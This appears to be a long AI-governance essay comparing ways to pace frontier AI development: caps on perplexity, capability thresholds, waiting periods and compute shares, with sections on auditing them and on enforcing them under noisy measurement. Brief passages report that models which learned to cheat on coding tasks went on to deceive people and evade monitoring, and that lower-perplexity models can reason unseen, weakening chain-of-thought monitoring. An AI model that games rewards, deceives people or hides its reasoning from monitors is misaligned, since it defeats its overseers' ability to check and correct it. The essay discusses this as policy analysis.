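| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If labs had promised not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the promise, while the much more capable o3 would have complied by a wide margin. Loss also barely changed across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, although their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

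*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Kaplan's concerns that a cap would also give labs a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the time looking for better ways to train. The commentary by 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A lab could therefore respect the cap and build a more dangerous model than it would have without one.

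A cap on pretraining perplexity would roughly halve the speed of progress, judging by the 19 downloadable models examined in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. The share of progress that would remain under a cap could be anywhere from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is not sure that this result applies to the leading labs, especially if a cap made them put all their effort into later training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone.

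Loss does track one specific danger, however. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing anything down, which makes them harder to monitor this way. A limit on loss could help preserve this monitoring even if it did little to slow progress in general, and that fits Altman and Brockman's idea of where the first threshold should be.

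A lab could also make its score worse on purpose. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some of the real text a probability of zero. Any auditor would spot that, but a subtler version might be enough to hide progress. Suppose one symbol makes up 1% of the test text, and a model gives that symbol a one-in-a-million chance each time instead of the 50% it could have given. This adds about 0.13 to the model's loss. If OpenAI's scores use natural logarithms, that would hide about ten months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate.

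Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any hidden ability. But even a competent auditor may not know what counts as cheating. For good engineering reasons, a lab might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or change how it divides text into tokens, and raise its loss as a side effect.

Labs also don't yet measure loss on a common scale. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the curves from OpenAI and Anthropic can be compared in shape but not in height, because each lab uses its own data and units. This is probably the easiest problem to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make a common test set without much trouble, and Ivanov found that it made little difference whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture. With a common test, a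 lab could check its loss during training and stop just short of an agreed figure, so accidental breaches should be rare.

The longer a cap lasted, the more tempted labs would be to breach it deliberately. They would keep discovering better methods that they could not fully use, so a breach would let them jump further ahead. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call an overhang, and say that almost every way of slowing AI has some version of it. They still support a limit on perplexity, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, but they would like it to cover the search for better methods too.

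### What a model can do

A more direct approach is to set the limit at the dangerous ability itself. Frontier safety frameworks name abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The importance of such a limit is obvious, whereas a limit set at a loss of 0.75 would need explaining.

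The difficulty is deciding how much help is enough to count. The forum describes a test in which novices carry out a harmless simulation of the key steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures the model's help.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if a model raises people's success rate by at least 5 percentage points. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 10 succeed without the model and 16 succeed with it. The estimated effect is 6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 15, so the model might have far exceeded the threshold or not helped at all. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would require about 2,150 people in each group. Two honest teams running the smaller trial could easily reach opposite conclusions. The two witnesses in Hoffman and colleagues'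 model face the same problem with any continuous scale.

The result also depends on choices that the threshold leaves open. A second-year biology student might or might not count as a novice. The simulation might leave out the step that stops most real attackers. A more serious choice is what the comparison group may use. If it can use last year's model, each new model may add only 3 points to the one before and never cross a 5-point line, even though five generations have added 15. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could therefore give the comparison group generous resources, set a short time limit or write clumsy instructions for the model, and still report the result truthfully.

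Developers could avoid some of this by using a general index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes one that combines many tests by estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so models can be compared even if they have not all taken the same tests. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a "freeze" that would bar developers from using models above a chosen level for AI research. An index gives everyone a common measure, but two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they know about viruses.

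Since a threshold can hold on a coarse scale, broad tiers may be more promising than a precise figure. A developer could define the lowest tier as models that give novices no measurable help and the highest as models with which most novices succeed, with only a few tiers in between. Observers would still disagree about models near each boundary, but there would be fewer boundaries.

### A waiting period

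Amodei proposed a different way to deal with an ability that has no natural dividing line, which was to base the limit on time. The ability ranges from unremarkable research tasks that companies have used AI for over many years, such as writing code to filter data, to AI building its own successor without any human involvement, which might one day happen. Under his proposal, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. An agency could later extend the period. Anthropic is voluntarily experimenting with the same idea, using a 14-day period.

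Days are easy to count, but it is harder to tell which models Anthropic's commitment covers. It applies to a model that "advances the frontier", which could mean better than any other at Anthropic, better than any that the public can use, or better than anything Anthropic's rivals have in secret. Anthropic can always check only the first of these.

The phrase also lets a lab avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose "advances" means a gain of at least 5 points on a capability index, and a lab with a model at 170 produces new ones at 174, 178 and 182. If the lab compares each model with the one before, none of them has to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The model at 174 would still be exempt, but the one at 178 would have to wait because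 it is 8 points above the model at 170.

The other important phrase is "aimed at improving" capabilities. An engineer who asks the new model on the fifth day to speed up the software that serves customers has a commercial purpose, even if the same software later speeds up training. A researcher who uses the model to find flaws in another model's reasoning may be aiming at safety, but a colleague could use the results to make that model smarter. Because the wording depends on purpose, neither the engineer nor the researcher has clearly broken the promise, but both may have weakened its effect.

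annawang replaces the question of purpose with a simpler one. During the wait, staff could use the new model only for safety testing. To fix the starting date, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the wait would begin when the auditor received it. This removes the argument about when training ended, since any later version has a different fingerprint and needs its own wait. An auditor could allow an exception for one named model in an emergency, such as when the developer needs a corrected version to deal with one that is already doing damage. Under this rule, the engineer with the customer software would plainly be in breach on the fifth day. The rule would also prevent a lot of harmless work, but it is much closer to Schelling's "no gas".

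Critics mostly think 14 days is too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. The dates are highly uncertain, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
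|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate puts the effect slightly too low. A 14-day wait also has a modest effect, because researchers can keep working with the previous model and lose only the advantage of the better one. Lifland nevertheless calls the commitment non-negligible and sees value in practising it. An AI Futures Project proposal cited by annawang would go much further, allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

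A company that wanted to keep the promise and lose as little as possible could prepare hundreds of experiments during the two weeks and hand them all to the new model on the fifteenth day. It could also release the model to customers at once and let a partner company use it for research. Starting a day early would gain the company very little, so it would be less tempted to do that than to read "aimed at" generously, which could gain it all 14 days.

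### The share of compute for capabilities research

A cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research could slow development more. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. But they admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply. They count any compute that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running AI systems inside the company to support that work.

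Customers' conversations are one hard case. In Dean and Larsen's example, counting the conversations that the company later trains on raises capabilities research from 64% to 66% of its compute. Under a 65% cap, counting them would break the company's promise. The company may also not decide until June to train on conversations from March, after it has published an honest figure of 64% for March. The rule would have to specify whether the company must correct March's figure or add the 2% to June's.

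Some research serves both safety and capabilities, and how it is classified depends on the definition. Under Anthropic's "aimed at" wording, Favaro and Clark's project, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, would probably count as safety research. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, all of it counts as capabilities research. That avoids an argument about whether the project is 30% or 60% safety, but it makes the safety team compete with product teams for the same limited chips, and the company may drop the project. The definition is also inexact. It covers "any positive capabilities effects", but the category for exempt research allows minimal ones, so an auditor would still have to decide what counts as minimal.

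Suppose an AI agent working inside the company spends a day repairing the software that assigns jobs to chips, and both safety and capabilities experiments then run faster. Dean and Larsen want companies to record which research jobs each agent starts, but this agent started none. Since Westover and Sheffield prefer to over-count, they would probably put the repair under capabilities. They also think tasks that use very little compute hardly matter, so a single repair could go in either category. But if agents doing this sort of work use a tenth of the company's chips, the choice of category could move the total by ten percentage points.

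Dean and Larsen think the exact definition isn't very important, so long as companies can't use exempt compute to greatly improve their models. That may be true if the aim is only to slow AI down. The exact definition matters more for a voluntary norm, because employees who read the rule differently are unlikely to act together.

Westover and Sheffield note that counting everything an AI company does would be a perfectly simple definition. They reject it because it would leave no exempt compute for safety research or for customers, whose access spreads power and information about what models can do. If auditors found the categories too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would first consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development. Dropping an exemption makes the line more exact but gives the company less reason to move compute to something useful.

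Even the unit of measurement is open to dispute, because companies use several kinds of chip. Suppose a company has 40 new chips doing capabilities research and 60 old ones serving customers. If a new chip counts as 1.5 old ones, capabilities research uses exactly 50% of its compute. If a new chip counts as two, the share is 57%. A company could also meet a percentage cap by growing instead of cutting capabilities research. If it used 64 of its 100 units of compute for that research, it could keep using 64 under a 20% cap once it had 320 units. A limit on the absolute amount would prevent this, but it would be harder on companies that expand to serve more customers.

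### How the five compare

elifland and romeo consider compute caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-term benefits. The combination would also close some gaps. A company that saved up its experiments for the fifteenth day would run into the cap, and one that made its research more efficient to get round the cap would still have to wait before using its best model. But a company could break either promise on chips that nobody monitors, so Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period needs outside checks on compute.

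A waiting period with a filed starting date and an exception only for safety testing looks like the best voluntary norm to start with. It slows development less than a strict cap on compute, but staff would seldom have to guess whether their colleagues agreed that something was a breach. The ratings below are rough judgements, and "visibility" means what people outside the company could see without special access.

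| Yardstick | Exactness | Link to danger | Ease of gaming | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | High for pretraining, lower once later stages count | Weak, and weaker each year as efficiency improves | Easy, through better methods or a larger teacher model | Medium, since outsiders can make rough estimates |
| **Perplexity** | High if labs share a test | Medium for pretraining and monitoring, weak for later training | Easy without a technical auditor | Low unless labs publish scores |
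| **Capability levels** | Low, except in broad tiers | Strong | Fairly easy, through the choice of test and comparison | Medium for released models, low for internal ones |
| **Waiting period** | High for the days, low for "advances" and "aimed at" | Medium, and small at 14 days | Fairly easy as worded, harder if only safety testing is allowed | Low, unless an auditor records the start |
| **Share of compute** | Medium, because of mixed projects and chips | Medium to strong under a strict cap | Moderate, through relabelling, growth or partner companies | Low without an audit |

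## Whether outsiders can check a compute commitment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Nobody outside the company could say for certain whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

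### The 20% promise

The promise gives a percentage, a starting date and a period, but "over the next four years" can mean several things. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that nobody told the team which meaning was right. Someone familiar with the team's work listed three possibilities: 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

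If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the team would get 20 units a year under the first reading and 5 under the second, while under the third it might get almost nothing until July 2026. The commitment also counted only compute secured by 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, even the 20 units a year under the first reading would be only 2.5% of its compute in the fourth year.

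Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 total. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

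The loosest reading allowed OpenAI to provide 1–2% for the first three years and gives it until July 2027 to provide the rest. This defence is hard to believe from a company that closed the team after ten months, but OpenAI could say that other safety work counts towards the total.

Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its commitment because the records were inside the company, which did not respond to Kahn's questions. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and would change the agreements. An auditor with access to the quarterly budgets could quickly have worked out how much compute the team received, but not how much OpenAI owed the team, because OpenAI had never chosen between the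 possible readings of its commitment.

In August 2026, OpenAI published another 20% figure, saying that new safety monitoring added about that much to its compute use (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the company monitors everything it runs, monitoring takes 20 of every 120 units of compute, or about 17% of the total. If it monitors only half of its work, monitoring takes 10 of every 110 units, or about 9%. Anyone counting monitoring towards a safety promise would need to know how much of its work OpenAI monitors.

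### What outsiders can see

Outsiders know much more about how many chips a company has than about what it does with them. A United Nations brief (2025) gives two reasons why compute is easier to verify than most things about AI. Only a few companies have enough of it to matter, and people can measure it, for example in operations per second. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need building permits and electricity, and their cooling equipment shows up in satellite photographs.

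A data centre that draws 300 megawatts could hold about 214,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, because each needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of cooling and other equipment is included. It could hold 150,000 newer chips that need 2 kilowatts each, although each of these does more computing. An analyst who knows which chips the company bought can narrow the estimate, and chipmakers' sales figures help too. In January 2026, Epoch AI used such evidence to estimate that the world's AI chips together had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s.

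Estimates for a single model are much rougher. Epoch AI calls an estimate of a model's training compute "confident" when it considers there to be a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of three. For an estimate of 10²⁶ operations, that range is about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶. The factor is ten for "likely" estimates and about thirty for "speculative" ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that only some leading models have confident estimates, because companies publish so little.

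It is even harder for outsiders to see how a company divides its chips, because a building full of them looks the same from above whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The best outside evidence tends to come from company finances. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. That puts research and development at about 71% of the total, but if each amount could be off by half a billion dollars, the share could be anywhere from 64% to 79%.

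An estimate like this could show that a company was far above a 15% cap, but it would be too imprecise to distinguish 15% from 18%, and it would usually arrive months late.

### Verified compute disclosures

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed giving outsiders regular, audited figures, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the chips it knows about are doing what the company says and that the company is not using any others.

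The first step is logging. As Dean and Larsen describe it, a database records the chip type, time and number of chip-hours for every job that runs on the company's chips. For a research job, it also records the owner, the code and data used, and whether an AI agent started the job. For a customer's request, it records the account and whether the company will later train on the conversation. The log includes the text of conversations unless the customer's contract forbids the company to keep it.

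In the second step, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. It also sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, with AI systems doing some of the sorting and people doing the rest. The line between the two categories is the hardest part to define. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle because chips were broken, kept as spares, or newly delivered and not yet in use.

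The percentage of compute a company reports for research depends on whether idle chips count toward the total. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and leaves 7% idle. If it left the idle chips out of the total, the same research would be 64 of 93 units, or 69%. Under a 15% cap, leaving out the same share of idle chips would move a company from 15% to about 16%, putting it in breach. A company could also report chips as idle while using them for research, though an auditor might notice that they were drawing too much electricity.

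In the third step, the company would publish the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, how it converts between chips, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had counted as non-capabilities research, chosen at random but with a higher chance for projects that used more compute.

Such a sample would catch large-scale mislabelling but often miss small amounts. If a fraction f of the compute in this category really went to capabilities research, and readers can recognise a mislabelled project, the chance that at least one turns up among 30 is

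1 − (1 − f)³⁰.

The chance of detection is 96% if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, 79% if a twentieth is, and 45% if a fiftieth is. In the slowed-down version of Dean and Larsen's example, non-capabilities research takes 11% of the company's compute. If the company hid capabilities research using one percentage point of its compute in that category, about a tenth of the category would be mislabelled, and readers would probably find out within a single report.

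A third-party auditor then verifies the disclosure, which companies would at first include in the safety framework that California already requires them to publish. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives would take more care to find out the true figure if they could be liable for a false one, as in financial disclosures.

The AI Futures Project's plan would require a company to devote at least 25% of its compute to safety and publish nearly all the code and results from that compute. The group says this would reduce the sorting auditors have to do, because they would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. If the company did capabilities research under the safety label, its rivals would get the results too.

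### How a disclosure could mislead

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their method would be good enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would have so much to gain by evading it. They worry most about two loopholes that a company can use without lying outright: having research done on someone else's chips, and describing capabilities research as something else. They recommend that companies explicitly state that they are doing neither. A partner company's research with the developer's own model would appear in the log as serving a customer. A small group of employees could also deceive the auditor without the leadership's knowledge.

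Proposed legislation also leaves some of these gaps open. A California bill introduced in December 2026 would, from April 2027, cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but point out that it does not require independent verification of the published figures until October 2028. The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations, so a company with many kinds of chip could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

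Dean and Larsen think that with further measures an auditor could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, which seems the more natural meaning for a method that accounts for every chip, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%. They say they are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal, which they published quickly because they thought the situation was urgent.

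### Evaluators, inspectors and chips

An auditor who visits once a year sees mostly what the company has prepared. Evaluators who work inside the company can also overhear a researcher complain about a lack of chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now wants legislation to require such evaluators.

Two companies have voluntarily begun to admit outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received employee-like access. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators.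 Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Evaluators like these could probably have discovered within a week that OpenAI was refusing the Superalignment team's requests for compute. But six people cannot read the records of millions of jobs, so they would need the logs as well. They also lack a bank examiner's legal powers, so the company that invited them can ask them to leave, though outsiders would then at least know that something was wrong.

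Outside auditors' job may become harder as AI agents do more of the research. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than auditors' methods. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that companies move resources away from automated AI research only if that research passes a threshold of severe risk. Under this proposal, auditors would have to judge what a company's AI systems were doing as well as how many chips they used.

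Governments that do not trust each other would need methods that rely less on a company's goodwill. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of keeping track of chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start immediately, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Alternatively, new chips could prove their location by answering a signal from a computer whose location is known. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it.

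Neither method shows what a chip is doing. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would first determine whether the chips in these facilities were training new models or running existing ones. This is easier than telling whether an experiment is for safety or capabilities, because training a model and running one are different kinds of activity. Governments would enforce a separate ban on dangerous research by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. This is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

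The technology for checking what chips do without exposing a company's secrets is not yet ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let some data centres reopen, but even the best of these tools cannot monitor a data centre that inspectors do not know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rival countries, sets this problem aside as more political than technical.

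| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images, permits and chip sales** | Roughly how many chips a company has | What the chips are doing |
| **Audited disclosures** | How the company divided the chips in its logs | Chips outside the logs and mislabelled research |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Whether the published figures match what staff see | Anything that a few people lack the time or permission to examine |
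| **Inspectors and location checks** | Whether known chips are where their owner says | Data centres nobody has declared, and the purpose of the work |

Audited disclosures and embedded evaluators look like the best combination for a voluntary cap on capabilities research. They are the only methods here that address how a company divides its chips, and companies can adopt them without a treaty. Outside estimates are still useful for checking the total. If the logs cover 600,000 chips but the company's electricity use suggests a million, the auditor should ask about the other 400,000.

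### Cooperating when the evidence is unreliable

Even an honest audit will contain some error, so a company that keeps to its cap will sometimes appear to have broken it. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a version of this problem in cartels, where firms have agreed to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. When the price falls, a firm can't tell whether another firm cheated or customers bought less.

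If the firms ignored low prices, all of them would cheat. If they ended the agreement for good the first time the price fell, bad luck would soon destroy it. Green and Porter showed that they can instead agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, every firm goes back to competing for a fixed period, and then they all cooperate again. A firm will keep to the agreement if

G ≤ ΔP × W,

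where G is what it would gain by cheating, ΔP is how much cheating would raise the chance of a price war, and W is what a price war would cost it.

If this works, nobody ever cheats, so the firms know that every low price is bad luck. They have to fight the price war anyway, because cheating would become worthwhile if they excused a low price as probably innocent. Porter had already found alternating periods of cooperation and price war in an American railway cartel of the 1880s, although real price wars can have other causes.

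In an AI slowdown, an auditor's published figure could serve the same purpose as the market price in a cartel. Everyone sees the same figure, so they don't have to rely on separate estimates. It is also better evidence than a price because it shows which company may have broken the agreement, so people can respond to that company alone. But if rivals respond by racing again, people outside the industry bear some of the danger, whereas a price war at least gives customers lower prices. It would be safer for the company to lose customers temporarily.

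If people always accept that a reading over a voluntary compute cap was probably a mistake, developers have little reason to stay under the cap. But people who do respond to such readings will sometimes punish a company that did nothing wrong.

### A cap of 15% and an error of two points

Suppose developers adopt Dean and Larsen's 15% cap on capabilities research, and an auditor publishes a figure for each company every two weeks. The figures are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds are within 2 points of the true value.

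If the auditor flagged every figure above the 15% cap, it would wrongly accuse a company exactly at the cap half the time. It might therefore allow a tolerance band, a margin above the cap within which a measured excess does not count as a breach. With a band of 3.3 points, it would flag only figures above 18.3%, and a company exactly at the cap would have a 5% chance of a false alarm in each report.

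But there are 26 reports a year. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.74.

If five companies all stay exactly at the cap, there is a 99.9% chance that the auditor will wrongly flag at least one of them during the year. People might soon learn to ignore the flags. A company could reduce its chance of a false alarm to about 10% a year by aiming for 13%, but it would give up 2 points that the agreement allows.

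The auditor could widen the band to 5.8 points or judge companies on their average for the whole year. Averaging 26 independent figures reduces the standard deviation from 2 points to 2/√26, or about 0.39, so a band of 0.65 points is enough.

| Rule | Chance of a flag in a year at a true share of 15% | At 16% | At 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag any report above 18.3% | 74% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Flag any report above 20.8% | 5% | 19% | 53% |
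| Flag a yearly average above 15.65% | 5% | 81% | Almost 100% |

The wider band protects honest companies, but a company that used 17% all year would have an almost even chance of going undetected. Yearly averaging gives honest companies the same protection and catches most small breaches.

However, a yearly average can hide large swings. A company could use 5% for six months and 25% for the next six, and still average 15%. Nobody would respond until the year was over, and AI can change a lot in that time.

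Averaging also removes only errors that vary from one report to the next. If an auditor gives a new chip too little weight, every figure will be wrong in the same direction, as the American estimates of Soviet tests around the 150-kiloton limit were. Suppose a lasting error accounts for 1.5 points of the 2-point standard deviation. (The part that varies is then about 1.3 points, because standard deviations do not simply add up.) The yearly average still has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the auditor would have to set the line at about 17.5% instead of 15.65%.

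### What a company could gain inside the band

A tolerance band also gives companies an incentive to treat its outer edge as the real limit. A company that could predict or influence the auditor's errors might use 18.3% of its compute for capabilities research and never be flagged. That is 22% more than the cap allows, and with the wider band it could use 39% more. For a company with a million chips, the excess would be 33,000 or 58,000 chips running all year.

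A company that cannot predict the errors faces the choice that Green and Porter describe. Suppose each extra percentage point of compute is worth $1 million to the company over two weeks. Under the first rule, just above 15%, each extra point raises the chance of a flag by about 5.1 percentage points. A flag must therefore cost the company at least about $20 million ($1 million divided by 0.051) for staying at the cap to be its best choice. The same calculation gives the penalties for the other two rules. An honest company would also pay these penalties after a false alarm.

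| Rule | Penalty per flag needed to prevent a small excess | Average yearly cost of false alarms to a company at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any report above 18.3% | $20 million | $25 million |
| Flag any report above 20.8% | $340 million | $16 million |
| Flag a yearly average above 15.65% | $100 million | $5 million |

A wider band makes false alarms rare, but the penalty has to be about 17 times as large. Customers and employees who respond to a breach of a voluntary norm may not be able to impose a penalty that large. These penalties also deter only small excesses. A company that went from 15% to 64% would gain $49 million every two weeks, more than a $20 million penalty, so a flagrant breach would require a much stronger response.

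The false alarms are like Green and Porter's price wars in that honest companies have to bear their cost for the norm to hold. Better measurement reduces that cost. If the auditor's standard deviation were 1 point instead of 2, the first rule could flag figures above 16.65%, and both of its dollar amounts would halve.

The companies could also replace the tolerance band with a running balance, in which an excess one year lowers the next year's cap by the same amount and a shortfall raises it. An honest company would lose a little in some years because of measurement errors and gain it back in others. A company that exceeded its cap on purpose would, on average, lose the full excess from the next year's cap, and nobody would have to decide whether the excess was deliberate.

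This scheme's weakness is that compute may be worth more now than later. A company that expected AI to start improving itself within the year would gladly use an extra point today and give one back later, if anyone could still force it to. The agreement could require two points back for every point over, but then an honest company would also lose more whenever the auditor's figure was too high.

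## What the developers' record shows

A cap on capabilities research is still a proposal, so nobody has had to judge a company that used 17% under a limit of 15%. But AI companies have made many other promises since 2023, some exact and some vague, and how well they have kept them is some evidence of whether precision helps. That record covers only a few companies over three years in which a lot else changed.

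### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to let testers try to make their models misbehave before release (red-teaming), to publish reports on what their models could do, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep these promises until laws covered the same issues.

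Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the commitments' wording. The promise about risks to society, for example, became four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Leaks and news reports did not count, so a company that kept a promise but published no evidence of it earned no point.

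OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3% (4 points). The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

### Why the clearer promise scored worse

The commitment on model weights was one of the more concrete ones. It named three practices: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. The commitment to "advancing AI safety research" was much vaguer. The worst result came from one of the clearer commitments, which at first sight counts against the idea that precision helps.

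But the comparison isn't fair. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and strong security is expensive. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect. It is also easier to score well on a vague question. A single research paper might show that a company advances safety research, whereas only evidence of a specific programme can show that it looks for insider threats. The low scores may be partly due to clear wording, which makes a failure easier to see.

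The companies that signed first tended to score higher, but they were also mostly the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports. Apple signed only five months before the scoring period ended. The scores also don't measure whether a company did anything it would not have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence needed to show that a company has met it. The existing commitments were ambiguous, so the researchers had to decide what counted as meeting them, but they did not test whether companies keep precise promises more often.

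The White House also changed which models the commitments covered. In July 2023 they applied to models more powerful than the industry's best, such as GPT-4. In September they applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. If a small company's new model was better than its last one but worse than GPT-4, the July wording would not have covered it, but the September wording would have required the company to test it. Changing a boundary can therefore strengthen a commitment. However, neither version specified how to measure "more powerful", and both exempted a new model slightly weaker than the company's flagship.

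### Numbers that left the safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are a better test, because the companies chose the thresholds themselves and have revised them several times. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each framework originally set a numerical interval, measured in effective compute, between tests of the company's models for dangerous abilities.

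| Company | When the first version called for new tests | What a later version said |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | A fourfold rise, or six months of improvements after training (October 2024) |
| **OpenAI** | After a twofold rise | No figure (April 2025) |
| **Google DeepMind** | After a sixfold rise, and every three months of further training | No figure (February 2025) |

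Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six after a slight breach. When it announced the October 2024 version of its policy, it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and judged that this had posed minimal risk. It argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. That is reasonable, and the three days probably made no difference to safety. But Schelling's followers would expect an arbitrary limit to be relaxed once it became inconvenient, because a longer one is easy to defend when nothing is special about the original number.

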